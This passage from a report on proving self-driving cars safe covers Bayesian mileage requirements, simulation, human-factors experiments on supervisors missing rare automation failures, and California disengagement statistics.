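- The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal, a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate.
- No car can do better than one death per 10^15 miles, since a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is.

Infinitely many priors are consistent with these two statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

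If the test produces no deaths, the worst case puts the whole 90% on cars that only just meet the goal, and the other 10% on cars slightly worse than human drivers. Putting the 10% on terrible cars would be less pessimistic, because a terrible car would probably kill somebody during the test, while one that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to catch.

An assessor's 90% initial confidence that a car meets the goal can be pictured as 100 car designs, of which 90 just meet the goal and 10 are slightly worse than human drivers. If each design drives 69 million miles, about 89 of the good designs and between 4 and 5 of the bad ones finish without a death. Of the designs that finish without a death, 95% are therefore good, which reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% initial confidence, there are 10 good designs and 90 bad ones, and reaching 95% takes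 476 million miles. With even odds at the start, the same formula gives 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure.

The saving comes entirely from the prior. For an assessor who starts out 90% confident, the 69 million miles only have to reduce the remaining doubt from 10% to 5%. The argument therefore depends on the reasons for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no earlier opinion would need eight successes out of eight to reach 90%. For self-driving cars, each success would be a system shown to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and showing that for even one system would take billions of miles. A simple emergency-stopping system might have a longer record from other industries, but someone would still have to show that it catches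 this car's errors.

The method at least makes the assessor state the belief openly. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argued in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that nobody can be certain of a safety claim, so expert judgement will continue to play a part. Zhao and colleagues caution that no number of miles can support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, because the assessor expressed no belief about anything better. They also caution that the worst case depends on the question, so a prior that is pessimistic about whether the car beats the human rate can be optimistic about its expected death rate.

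### What one fatality does

Suppose the fleet has its first fatal crash just as it reaches 69 million miles. Cars as safe as human drivers would average 0.75 deaths over that distance, so one death would be unremarkable. But if the cars met the goal of being 100 times safer, the chance of a death would be less than 1%. The crash would therefore be strong evidence against the belief that made the short test possible.

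Under the conservative method, one death reduces confidence in the claim from 95% to almost zero. To restore 95% confidence, the fleet would need to drive about 1.56 billion miles in total with no further deaths, more than 22 times the original distance. Under the rule of three, one death adds 160 million miles to the distance required.

The penalty is so large because a death changes the worst case. With no deaths, the worst case was that good cars only just met the goal. After a death, it is that good cars are almost perfect, with one death per 10^15 miles. Such a car is the least likely to have had the crash, so the crash counts as evidence that the car is bad. The result is therefore sensitive to the lowest death rate assumed possible, which hardly mattered before. If the assessor could justify a minimum of one death per 10^12 miles, the total would drop to about 920 million miles.

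It is debatable whether this is prudent or excessive. Someone who believes that a good car probably has a death rate near the goal, rather than a ten-thousandth of it or less, could reasonably accept fewer miles but would have to defend that belief. In Zhao and colleagues' example, with a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles after one fatality. A conventional Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. The figures differ because the two methods start from different assumptions, which no test has checked.

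The calculation also assumes that the company does not change the car. If engineers repair a fault that caused the crash, they have a different car, and they need a reason to count the miles driven before the repair.

### New software and new cities

The figures so far depend on a constant failure rate, but companies often update their software and move into new places, which can change the rate. Counting every past mile towards the newest version would overstate the evidence for it, but restarting the count with each update would mean the test never ended.

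Zhao and colleagues put the question in terms of doubt. A car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the assumptions above. The company now releases a new version, or takes the same car to a second city. How many more miles it needs depends on how sure the assessor is that the death rate has not become worse:

| Doubt that the new version or city is no worse | Further miles without a death |
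|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | about 19 million |
| 20% | about 170 million |

With 20% doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs more than twice the mileage that the old one originally needed. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal, but has only an 80% belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. An assessor with direct reasons for 90% confidence in the new version could discard the old record and ask for 69 million miles.

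Extra miles on the old version help only up to a point. With 1% doubt about the update, about 93 million miles on the old version would have been enough to release the new one without further driving. With 20% doubt, no amount would be enough, because the conclusion allows only 5% doubt and the old version's miles can't rule out that the update broke something. In this model, an extremely long perfect record can even weaken the case for the new version, because it suggests that the old one is extraordinarily good, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

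A company needs fewer miles of driving if it can give good reasons to believe that each update is harmless. Zhao and colleagues mention regression tests, which rerun situations the car has handled before, and simulation before release. The safety-argument templates by Bloomfield and colleagues also treat changes to the system as needing their own evidence. But a company that puts its doubt about an update at 1% when it should be 20% will stop 150 million miles too early.

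Insurers have the same problem when they price coverage for a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, describes each software release as a discontinuous change in the insured risk. Jang modelled 648 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. The model estimates each city's crash rate by combining that city's own record with data from the other cities, and the city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. Pooling the cities also predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately, so experience carries over between cities to some extent.

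That finding is about expected crash frequency, which is what an insurer needs. It does not put a conservative limit on deaths, and it relies on the cities being similar. Four cities provide little data for checking that similarity. Jang calculated that it would take about twelve cities to tell whether a more refined measure of similarity improved the predictions.

### Simulation, accelerated tests and near misses

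A simulator can run far more miles than any fleet can drive. By the time of Zhao and colleagues' paper, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on roads. If simulated miles counted in full, 10 billion without a death would put the upper bound on the death rate at 1/36 of the human rate. But they count in full only if the simulation contains the same hazards as the real world, equally often, and the program checking the results detects every failure. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, writing that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that the doubt was now whether the test equipment and its way of classifying results as right or wrong could be trusted. Zhao and colleagues use simulation only as one reason for the assessor's prior confidence.

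Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so accelerated testing makes dangerous moments more frequent and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles in ordinary traffic. The testers make it happen every 10 miles, a thousand times as often, and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right crash rate on average after far fewer miles. But the testers have to know how often the manoeuvre really happens. If the true figure is once every 1,000 miles, their estimate for that type of crash will be ten times too low. They also cannot accelerate a hazard that nobody put into the simulation.

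The University of Michigan's Mcity test centre has tried this as an independent tester. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated copy of the centre's streets and filled it with simulated human drivers. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The close match is encouraging, but the simulation may still lack the situations that a self-driving system would handle badly.

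The team then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in this traffic. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. At that rate, a few thousand miles of ordinary simulated driving would also have revealed the high crash rate. A car whose crash rate is close to a human's will be a harder test of the method, because hardly anyone can check the accelerated estimate for such a car against real crashes. The test also revealed that the car stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, which the developers fixed.

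Mcity also runs a test more like a driving test, with 14 set situations at several levels of difficulty. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of them. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. It had no collisions in the 50 cases at a crosswalk, each of which the testers ran three times. Even if all 150 runs were independent, by the rule of three the collision rate for that mix of cases could still be as high as one in 50. The team also tested a Tesla in two situations on the real track, and it passed both. This showed that such tests are practical, but it is little evidence of how often the car would crash. Passing a test like this is best treated as a minimum requirement.

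Near misses, minor crashes and injuries on real roads are far more common than deaths, but they can predict deaths only if the ratio between them is known for self-driving cars. Human drivers have about 71 reported injuries for every death. If a self-driving fleet had half the human injury rate because the collisions it avoided were mostly mild, and it had one death for every 20 injuries, its death rate would be nearly twice the human one. Measuring the fleet's ratio requires data on deaths, or on crashes severe enough to be a close substitute for them.

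## Experiments on people who monitor reliable automation

Experimenters can plant failures and measure the share that supervisors miss, which supervised road miles don't reveal. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s, using simulated radar tasks and cockpits, X-ray images, and cars on test tracks.

People miss or mishandle failures in nearly all of these experiments, but for different reasons. Some aren't paying attention, some see the problem but expect the machine to handle it, and others notice in time but have lost the skill to fix it. A company needs to know which cause it is dealing with, because a camera that detects drivers looking away won't help a driver who is looking straight at the obstacle.

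### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's laboratory work from 1950. Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols failed to report signals on their screens, and Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a simple imitation of the job. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, and jumped two steps 12 times every half-hour. The observer watched it for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. Observers missed roughly one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

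Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The double jumps came as often at the end of the session as at the beginning, so the decline is evidence about long watches, not about rare failures. It suggests that a safety driver's miss rate rises during a shift and that frequent breaks would help, but it gives no reason to think that the rate rises as the software improves.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search images for a target, as a baggage screener does, and varied the share of images that contained one. When that share fell from 50% to 1%, the fraction of targets people missed rose about fourfold.

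The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a city hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases were cancers. They found many cancers that the hospital's routine screening had missed.

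Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from millions of searches in a game where players looked for illegal items in luggage. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

| Study | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
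|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, artificial baggage screening | 7% (target in 50% of images) | 30% (target in 1% of images) |
| Evans and colleagues, breast X-rays | 12% (cancer in 50% of cases) | 30% (routine screening) |
| Mitroff and Biggs, luggage game | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) |

In the baggage experiment, the miss rate rose far too little to offset the drop in targets. Among 1,000 images, searchers would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets were common and 3 of 10 when they were rare, so the number of missed targets would fall by more than 90%. In the luggage game, the two changes could roughly cancel. The fraction missed was about nine times as high for the rarest items, which appeared at most about a seventh as often as the others. But "more than 1%" covers a range of frequencies, so the other items may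 have appeared much more than seven times as often as the rarest ones.

Mitroff told the association that searchers in the game seemed to respond to how often each particular item appeared, giving less priority to the rarest. If drivers do the same, someone who regularly corrects a car's clumsy merging may still be poor at catching errors from the heavy tail, such as a kind the car has never made before. The earlier example of common and rare faults assumed this.

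These percentages may not apply directly to driving. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of the misses were hasty answers. People who rarely see a target get used to answering "nothing there" and press the key too soon, and they miss fewer targets when they can correct their answers. A safety driver doesn't press a key every few seconds, so this kind of mistake has no obvious equivalent in driving. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Some machine errors are also easy to see, such as a car driving towards a wall.

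A driver has less time to look than a radiologist. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while an X-ray stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A cyclist in the car's path is more like the brief signal. Experiments cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that drivers, too, notice road hazards less when the hazards are rare.

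Mind wandering is another explanation for the misses, and it applies more directly to driving because drivers can keep their eyes on the road while thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and examined how often their minds wandered. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

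### Watching a machine that usually works

A supervisor has a further reason to relax that people in the search experiments lacked, because a machine is already doing the looking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Their 40 participants flew a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

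The automated routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability groups caught substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those whose routine varied. When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

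The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, so it does not measure how the miss rate changes as failures become rarer. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency to become complacent, describes an experiment that did vary the level of reliability. People caught a larger share of the failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people doing the whole job by hand. These results support Bainbridge's prediction about the direction of the effect. They also suggest that a safety driver with nothing to do but watch may do much better than a car owner who is also talking, eating or choosing music.

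Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested the extreme case, in which the automation failed only once in a session. People who had other tasks to do often missed the failure, and more of them missed it when it came late in the session than when it came early. Psychologists call a poor response after a period of perfect automation a first-failure effect.

This may be the most relevant result for a mature fleet. In the invented fleet used earlier, a full-time driver of the improved car would meet a hazardous error about once in 17 years, so almost every such error would be the first for the person who had to catch it. The relevant miss rate is therefore the rate among people who have never seen the machine make a dangerous mistake. An experiment that gives drivers practice with frequent failures will underestimate it.

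It is less certain that reliability itself makes the mind wander. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble: Mind Wandering Is Independent From Automation Reliability* describes an experiment at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, in which 16 volunteers supervised automation of varying reliability. The researchers expected minds to wander more when the automation was more reliable, but found that mind wandering did not depend on reliability. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. But if the finding holds, supervisors' minds wander even when the machine is mediocre, and the miss rate may start high instead of climbing steadily as the machine improves.

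### The argument over "complacency"

Parasuraman and colleagues put "complacency" in quotation marks in their title, and researchers have argued over the term since. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions share three elements: someone monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. The second element requires a standard for how often they should check.

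Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that experimenters had counted missed failures without establishing how often an ideal monitor would check. Even an ideal monitor misses some failures, so a miss does not prove that the person checked too little. Suppose a gauge fails once every 1,000 hours and shows the failure for ten seconds. An operator who glances at it once a minute makes 60,000 glances for every failure and still catches only one failure in six. To catch nearly all of them, the operator would have to look every ten seconds and neglect gauges that fail every day. It can therefore be rational to check a very reliable system rarely. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to record how often people looked and compare this with the best possible schedule.

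I find part of this hard to resist.

The 1993 experiment fits the argument well, because people neglected the automatic routine only when they had other work, and they may have moved their attention to where it was needed more. The argument applies less well to a safety driver, because watching the car is the driver's whole job and missing a failure may kill somebody.

Moray and Inagaki's point matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the miss rate. A pedestrian is in the same danger whether the driver was lazy or had allocated his attention sensibly. But if people have good reasons to check rarely, telling them to try harder will achieve little, and the company would do better to remove competing tasks or make failures easier to see. People can also misjudge how reliable a machine is. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review, notes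 that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error and to trust the system too much. They would then check too rarely even by an ideal monitor's standard.

### Taking over after a warning

After noticing a failure, a driver has to take control. Most experiments on takeovers study the easier case, in which the car asks the driver to do so. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual conditions ranging from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they had been holding a phone or another device.

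An average of 2.7 seconds does not show that the "at least several seconds" SAE International's 2021 edition gives a Level 3 user is enough for every driver. Many drivers can respond quickly while a few take much longer, and the slow drivers are the ones who crash. The average also covers only the time until drivers touch the wheel or the brake, and they may need longer to drive well.

More importantly, these times are measured from an alert. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, point out that the evidence on critical situations comes mainly from cars that alert the driver, and that much less is known about drivers who have to discover for themselves that the car won't act. Every Level 2 driver and every safety driver has to do this when the software fails to detect something.

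### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track near Gothenburg. All 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, but none worked on driving automation or as a test driver. Each supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour, almost without fault. After half an hour, the car in front swerved round an inflatable model of a stationary car or a full garbage bag, leaving the participant about three seconds before reaching it.

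In the first experiment, 30 people received only short instructions to supervise the car. They soon stopped supervising it reliably. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, one for almost 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only one person had begun to steer before it did.

The other 76 people had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because their car neither braked nor warned them. They also had more help than the first group. Sixteen read a two-page manual on the car's limits, and 60 had half an hour of classroom training, where they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road. All 76 got reminders when they looked away for too long, and 30 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

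| Preparation and reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, attention reminders | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom, attention reminders | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom, attention reminders | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | Car | 5 of 15 |
| Classroom, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | Bag | 4 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed (28%). With so few people, the true rate for drivers like these could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. Chance alone could easily produce the differences between the rows.

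Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed the videos of these 76 drivers and found that all but one had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the 21 drivers who crashed had braked. About half started to steer, but too late, and a third never put their hands on the wheel. Most of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle or had realised too late that it wouldn't. One had been about to steer but thought the car would go round the bag.

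People who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for the others. Of the 46 people who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. Drivers with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, or 21 metres away at 70 kilometres an hour, compared with 1.9 seconds, or 37 metres, for those with low trust.

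Drivers gave these ratings after the event, so a crash may have changed how they remembered their trust. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not a cause. But the video does show the late steering, which is consistent with a driver spending most of his three seconds waiting to see whether the car will act.

Expectation and inattention overlapped in some of these drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise a further analysis of the same drivers, which found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. In the classroom-trained group, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Drivers who trust the car a lot probably look away more and also wait longer when they look back. The experiment is strong evidence that looking at the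 road isn't enough, but weaker evidence that attention made no difference.

The study had no comparison group that drove by hand. Some manual drivers might also have hit a garbage bag, particularly on a track where, as a few participants remarked, hitting it would probably not have been dangerous. The 28% miss rate therefore applies to this situation and these people, and the automation may account for only part of it.

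### Lost skill, and how much the machine does

Automation can also erode people's skills, but too slowly for a half-hour experiment to show, so researchers have to test people who have already used it for years. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

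Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep these mental skills better if they actively follow the flight while the automation is flying. If so, pilots who don't pay attention eventually lose them, and hand-flying practice would restore only part of what they need. A study of sixteen pilots is too small to establish how fast such skills fade. The comparison with driving is also loose, because steering around a bag requires little planning. It is closer for a remote assistant, who has to reconstruct an unfamiliar scene from camera images.

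Researchers have also studied whether people recover worse from automation failures when the machine does more of the job. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments from aviation, process control and similar work. More automation improved routine performance, but when it failed, people were less aware of the situation and had more difficulty recovering. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that bigger trees fall harder.

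Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. They questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks carry over to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear study had not properly tested the effect. It remains unclear how far training and a realistic setting protect people. The disagreement also concerns how many functions the machine performs rather than how rarely it fails. A car that steers and brakes could come to fail a hundred times less often while performing the same functions, and the 18 experiments don't show how that would change the miss rate.

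### What the remedies achieve

Attention reminders change where people look. In the Volvo experiments, drivers who received reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time shortly before they encountered the obstacle, compared with 76% for drivers who didn't. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. But a test leader in the back seat monitored the drivers by watching their faces on video. A driver-monitoring camera that misreads sunglasses or a lowered head would work less well.

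It is unknown whether the reminders prevented any crashes. The first experiment had no reminders, but it is a poor comparison because the car began braking about two seconds before impact. The typical driver in the third experiment began to steer later than that, so nobody can tell how many drivers in the first would have swerved in time if the car had not braked. The study found that 28% of drivers crashed despite reminders, but the rate without them might have been 30% or 60%.

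Requiring hands on the wheel made no measurable difference. Nine of the 30 trained drivers with that requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it, and the drivers with the requirement did not steer any earlier. With only 30 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Pipkorn and colleagues also mention an experiment by Llaneras and others (2017) in which drivers who ignored attention reminders then had to hold the wheel, and more of them corrected a car that was drifting out of its lane without warning. Holding the wheel may help more when the car steers wrongly than when it fails to brake, because the driver can feel the steering error.

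Some systems enforce attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, but *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) notes that drivers can easily fool them by hanging an object on the wheel. Some cars shut the assistance off when the driver is inattentive, which gives the driver a reason to pay attention but doesn't correct a mistaken belief about what the car will do.

Training also had disappointing results. Of the 60 drivers who took the classroom course, 16 crashed, compared with 5 of the 16 who had only read the manual. The course took place up to two weeks before the drive, and Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built during half an hour of faultless driving may override what people learned in it. Most car owners get less preparation than this. Casner (2019), in *What Do We Tell Drivers*, discussed how to prepare drivers just as assistance systems were spreading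 from enthusiasts who paid extra for them to buyers of ordinary cars.

Inserting artificial failures is more promising in theory because it makes failures less rare. If supervisors regularly encounter planted errors, a real error is no longer the first failure they see, and the company can also measure the miss rate. The 1993 flight-simulator result supports the idea indirectly, because people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing.

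Results from visual search are mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing misses, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling searchers how they had done. It also produced more false alarms, which for a safety driver would mean more unnecessary takeovers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image, a common practice in breast screening.

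The recent experiments are a little more encouraging. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn but reports that inserted test targets can reduce it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports benefits from motivating searchers and from giving them false feedback on their performance. A company probably could not deceive its safety drivers for long, and all of these experiments used still images.

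Planting failures in a real car is also harder than adding a gun to an X-ray of a suitcase, because the failure has to look dangerous enough to be worth correcting while a hidden backup keeps the car safe. The second Volvo experiment included something close to this. Halfway through the drive, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 participants did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag, so one earlier failure evidently did not make them all alert to a different kind. Participants may even have learned from the drift that they did not need to act, because when they did nothing, the car eventually steered back by itself.

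Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that making the car keep its lane less precisely would probably lead drivers to steer more often and trust the system less. Less precise lane keeping would also take away some of the comfort people buy the system for. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that doesn't depend on the driver or make it unmistakable to drivers that they are the ones driving.

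### How far the laboratory is from the road

The Volvo drivers met an obstacle after roughly 20 miles. The original machine in the invented fleet makes a hazardous error every 100,000 miles, about 5,000 times less often. An experimenter would need about 250,000 hours of supervised driving to give 76 people one error each at that rate. Even the rarest items in the luggage game appeared far more often than dangerous errors do in a good self-driving car. Any estimate of the miss rate at realistic error frequencies is therefore an extrapolation.

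The miss rate probably keeps rising beyond the range of the experiments, since half an hour of good driving already had such an effect. But the rise can't simply follow the laboratory curve. Months with the same car may build more trust than half an hour does, or may teach the driver its weaknesses. A professional safety driver also has training, instructions and a job to lose, while the Volvo participants were trying the system for the first time.

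People also behave differently when they know they are in a study. They may expect the experimenter to have arranged something, which would make them more alert than an ordinary driver and the measured miss rate too low. They may also assume that nobody would let them come to harm, especially with two members of staff in the back seat, which would make them less alert and the measured rate too high. No one has established which effect is stronger.

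The breast-screening experiment avoids most of these problems because the radiologists were doing their real job and a planted case looked like any other. A comparable test of safety drivers would plant rare errors in working test cars over many months, with a backup to keep the errors safe. A company could then measure its own drivers' miss rate instead of relying on one from a track or hospital study.

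## What intervention records show

Intervention records come from ordinary driving, not from experiments with planted errors. The best-known public collection is California's. From 2014 until 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested self-driving cars there to report their disengagements. Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public, but noted that the companies filing them questioned their value.

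### What California counted

Each company filed an annual report giving the miles each test car had driven autonomously in each month and the date, location and cause of every disengagement (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*). Before December 2017, companies gave only monthly totals.

Companies could leave a lot of driving out of their California disengagement reports. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they did not have to include tests in other states, on private roads or in simulation, or tests of any system below SAE Level 3. They also did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which covers regular service rather than testing. The reports therefore did not cover Tesla owners using Level 2 driver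 assistance or Waymo's regular driverless service.

The Robot Report notes that California also left each company to determine what counted as a disengagement. Descriptions of the rule conflict. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that the state's term covered only certain safety-relevant events. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones.

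Disengagement rates depend heavily on which events are counted. Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, counted every event in which the self-driving mode went off during 6.1 million miles in Arizona in 2019. They simulated what the car would have done without the takeover and found contact with another road user in 27 cases, fewer than one in a thousand. The cars must therefore have disengaged more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles on average. In California that year, Waymo reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles, according to a news article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev. That is one every 13,200 miles, a rate nearly 60 times lower. The roads were different, but most of the gap probably exists because the California figure leaves out routine events, such as a driver taking the wheel at the end of a trip.

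### From one mile to 60,000

Early disengagement rates varied widely. The Robot Report recounted that, in the reports for 2017, Mercedes cars disengaged almost every mile, Zoox's every 160 miles and Nissan's every 208. Waymo's cars averaged 5,600 miles between disengagements, and that figure roughly doubled the next year, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). Crowe (2021) reported in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* that by 2020 Waymo had reached 29,945 miles and Cruise 28,520.

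The latest reports show that companies drove over 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025, about twice the 4.5 million of the year before. According to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), 552,895 of the earlier year's miles were in fully autonomous mode. In the latest state data, as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, Waymo had 174 disengagements in 3,346,709 miles, Zoox had 20 in 1,213,646 and Nuro had 244 in 157,561.

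| Reporting year | Waymo | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | 160 | – |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 1,030 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | – | – |
| 2020 | 29,900 | – | – |
| 2021 | 7,900 | – | – |
| 2024 | – | – | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 60,682 | 646 |

The table gives miles per disengagement. The 2018 figures for Zoox and Nuro and the 2021 figure for Waymo come from rates in news articles copied on techyes.pages.dev.

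A very high intervention rate can show that a car isn't ready to drive unsupervised, even if nobody knows what share of its errors the driver misses. For example, a car that needs its driver to intervene every mile or two can't run without one. A low rate isn't enough to show that a car is ready.

The differences between the better companies are harder to interpret. Zoox's cars drove about three times as far per disengagement as Waymo's in 2025, but that doesn't show they were three times as safe. Nor does the drop in Waymo's figure between 2020 and 2025 show that its cars became less safe while it greatly expanded its driverless service. Waymo had only 21 disengagements in 2020, so chance could account for much of the drop. Chance can't explain the difference between Waymo and Zoox in 2025, or Nuro's fall from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646, but both could have many causes besides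 safety. Cruise nearly matched Waymo in 2020, yet California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023.

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of Uber's plan to use Nuro's technology in robotaxis, misread an average when it described Nuro's cars as unable to go 700 miles without human intervention. If disengagements happen at random, a car that averages 646 miles between them has about a one in three chance of completing any given 700 miles without one.

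### Moving the number without changing the car

A company can improve its disengagement rate just by changing where it tests. Suppose a car disengages every 5,000 miles downtown and every 50,000 miles in the suburbs. With 80% of its driving downtown, it averages one disengagement per 6,100 miles. Cutting the downtown share to 20% raises the average to 17,900 miles. That is about a threefold improvement with no change to the car or its software, roughly as large as Nuro's change but in the opposite direction.

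New equipment can also change the rate. Waymo's count rose from 21 in 2020 to 292 in 2021, and its rate nearly quadrupled. The company attributed the increase to a new vehicle, according to a news article on techyes.pages.dev. Its existing cars may have performed as well as before. Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid in 2025, which may have affected its rate in a similar way, though the totals can't confirm this.

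The exemption for deployed service probably distorts the figures as well. Once a company's cars can run without a driver in one part of a city, those miles can move to a deployment permit and disappear from the disengagement reports. The remaining miles are more likely to involve new vehicles, new software and unfamiliar streets, so a company's success could make its reported rate worse.

Company policy also affects intervention rates, since a manager can tell drivers to take over earlier or later, or reclassify a type of event as routine. The state warned in its release that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Waymo and Cruise had made similar objections when they had the best figures. The arithmetic supports them, though companies might also say this to avoid scrutiny.

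Even competent human drivers can have high intervention rates. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 trainees at the company Vay who drove cars remotely in Las Vegas with a safety driver on board. The trainees were all licensed drivers who had completed a standard training programme. Safety drivers still overrode them for trainee mistakes 183 times in 14,292 kilometres, or about once every 49 miles. By miles per takeover alone, the trainees would rank far below Nuro's software. Delay and limited vision make remote driving harder than ordinary driving, but the main lesson is that safety drivers step in for many things that would not have ended in a crash.

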